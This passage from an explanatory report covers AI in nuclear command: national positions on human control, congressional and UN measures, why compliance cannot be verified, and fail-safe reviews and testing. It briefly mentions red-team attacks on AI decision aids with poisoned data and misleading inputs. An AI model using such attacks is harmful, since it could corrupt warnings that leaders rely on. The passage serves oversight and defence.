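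Russia is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states that hasn't made a clear official commitment to keep humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in that decision was "currently impractical". This is reassuring about the present but doesn't rule out a later change. India, Israel and North Korea haven't stated a clear official position on AI in nuclear command. Retired Indian officers have argued for human oversight, but they don't speak for the government.

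The US Congress has acted twice, with limited effect. In 2023, members of both houses introduced a bill to ban the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. The ban would have been legally binding, because the armed forces can't lawfully spend money in ways Congress has forbidden.

Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires "positive human actions". A machine that fired missiles by itself would conflict with this. But the section is a statement of policy with no penalty, and the parts that Hays quotes cover safeguards and the execution of an order, not the advice a president receives beforehand.

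The United Nations General Assembly, which can only make recommendations to governments, adopted its first resolution on military AI in general in December 2024. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and North Korea voted against. Countries were much more divided over a resolution specifically on AI in nuclear command, which the Assembly's disarmament committee approved in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. Voting against this resolution didn't necessarily mean opposing human control, since the United States had already promised to maintain it.

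In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* was still calling for agreements to turn the "broad political principle" of human control into practical safeguards.

### Why nobody can check the promises

A government could describe any of three hypothetical arrangements as human control. In the first, officers have ten minutes to compare a program's warning with the original radar data. In the second, they have one minute and see only the program's recommendation. In the third, the program prepares a launch and carries it out unless an officer presses a button to stop it. Only in the first would officers have a good chance of finding a mistake by the program.

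Diplomats have tried to define human control for conventional weapons since 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over how a weapon selects and attacks its targets. A 2024 UN report summarised other conditions that governments had proposed, including that people have enough information to judge the situation and can change a mission or shut the system down. Some of these conditions would suit nuclear command, but those that rely on intervening after launch would not, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. People would have to exercise all their control before launch.

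The major powers also disagree about the rules for conventional weapons. Russia rejects discussion of "meaningful" human control, and Britain says that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and its use. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. It avoids the phrase "in the loop" for these weapons because people could take it to mean that someone steers a weapon all the way to its target. The United States does use the phrase for nuclear weapons, which sets a stricter standard than for conventional ones.

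Even with an exact definition, compliance would be hard to verify. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count missiles and warheads. Software can't be counted that way. Inspectors might see an officer at a desk, but they couldn't tell how much of the officer's information came from AI, and engineers could change the program the next day. No country would let a rival study its launch software, because what inspectors learned could help an attacker.

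Participants in the 2025 FAS workshop feared that governments would therefore assume the worst about each other. A country that wrongly believed its enemy had automated its missiles might put its own missiles on higher alert. At RAND's workshops, some experts proposed monitoring the sensors that AI would need, because sensors are easier to see than software. Others suggested controlling the supply of powerful computer chips, but many participants doubted that this would work.

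Su and colleagues propose a narrower promise, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Experts don't believe any are in operation yet, so most countries would have little to give up. Russia might object because its nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo is meant to partly steer itself across an ocean, since radio signals travel badly under water. The ban might also have to cover drones and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, or a country could evade it by calling a weapon conventional.

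### Fail-safe reviews and risk assessments

A government can examine its own nuclear systems without a treaty. In a fail-safe review, independent experts look for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authorization. The United States commissioned one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold such reviews regularly and to cover AI in them.

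NTI argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind older reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before use. A review could therefore start with the president's decision and work backwards. For each item in a briefing, the reviewers would ask which sensor or person supplied it, which programs changed or summarised it, and whether anyone could still see the original. They could then insert a false report and see how far it travelled before someone stopped it. Such a test might have found how simulated missiles reached NORAD's live screens in 1979.

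The FAS memo describes a way to assess a single AI system before the armed forces adopt it. Testers would first measure how often the system invents facts, using material close to what it would handle in service, some of it probably secret. They would then check whether officers using it while tired, distracted or under pressure still notice its mistakes. Finally, a team posing as the enemy would attack both the software and its users with poisoned data and misleading inputs.

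Under the memo's proposal, several defence offices and the agency that looks after American warheads would write the rules. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply them, and the AI office would also join the council that oversees the nuclear arsenal. The memo has no official standing, because its author wrote it during a part-time fellowship. Its proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because Strategic Command would do part of the assessment and has told Congress it wants to use AI. An independent fail-safe review would be a useful check on this.

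No test could prove that a system was safe enough. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A crew that handled 300 realistic alarms correctly would have shown, at that level of confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, the crew would have to handle about 300,000 alarms without a mistake. That is too many for people to sit through, although a computer could run that many simulations.

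Participants in the 2026 FAS roundtable also stressed that AI models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one, so a system approved for one purpose may not be safe for another. Military staff might start using a program approved for sorting maintenance reports to summarise intelligence, because they already know how to use it. FAS therefore suggests "firebreaks", rules requiring a new review, new tests and new permission before a tool is used for more sensitive work.
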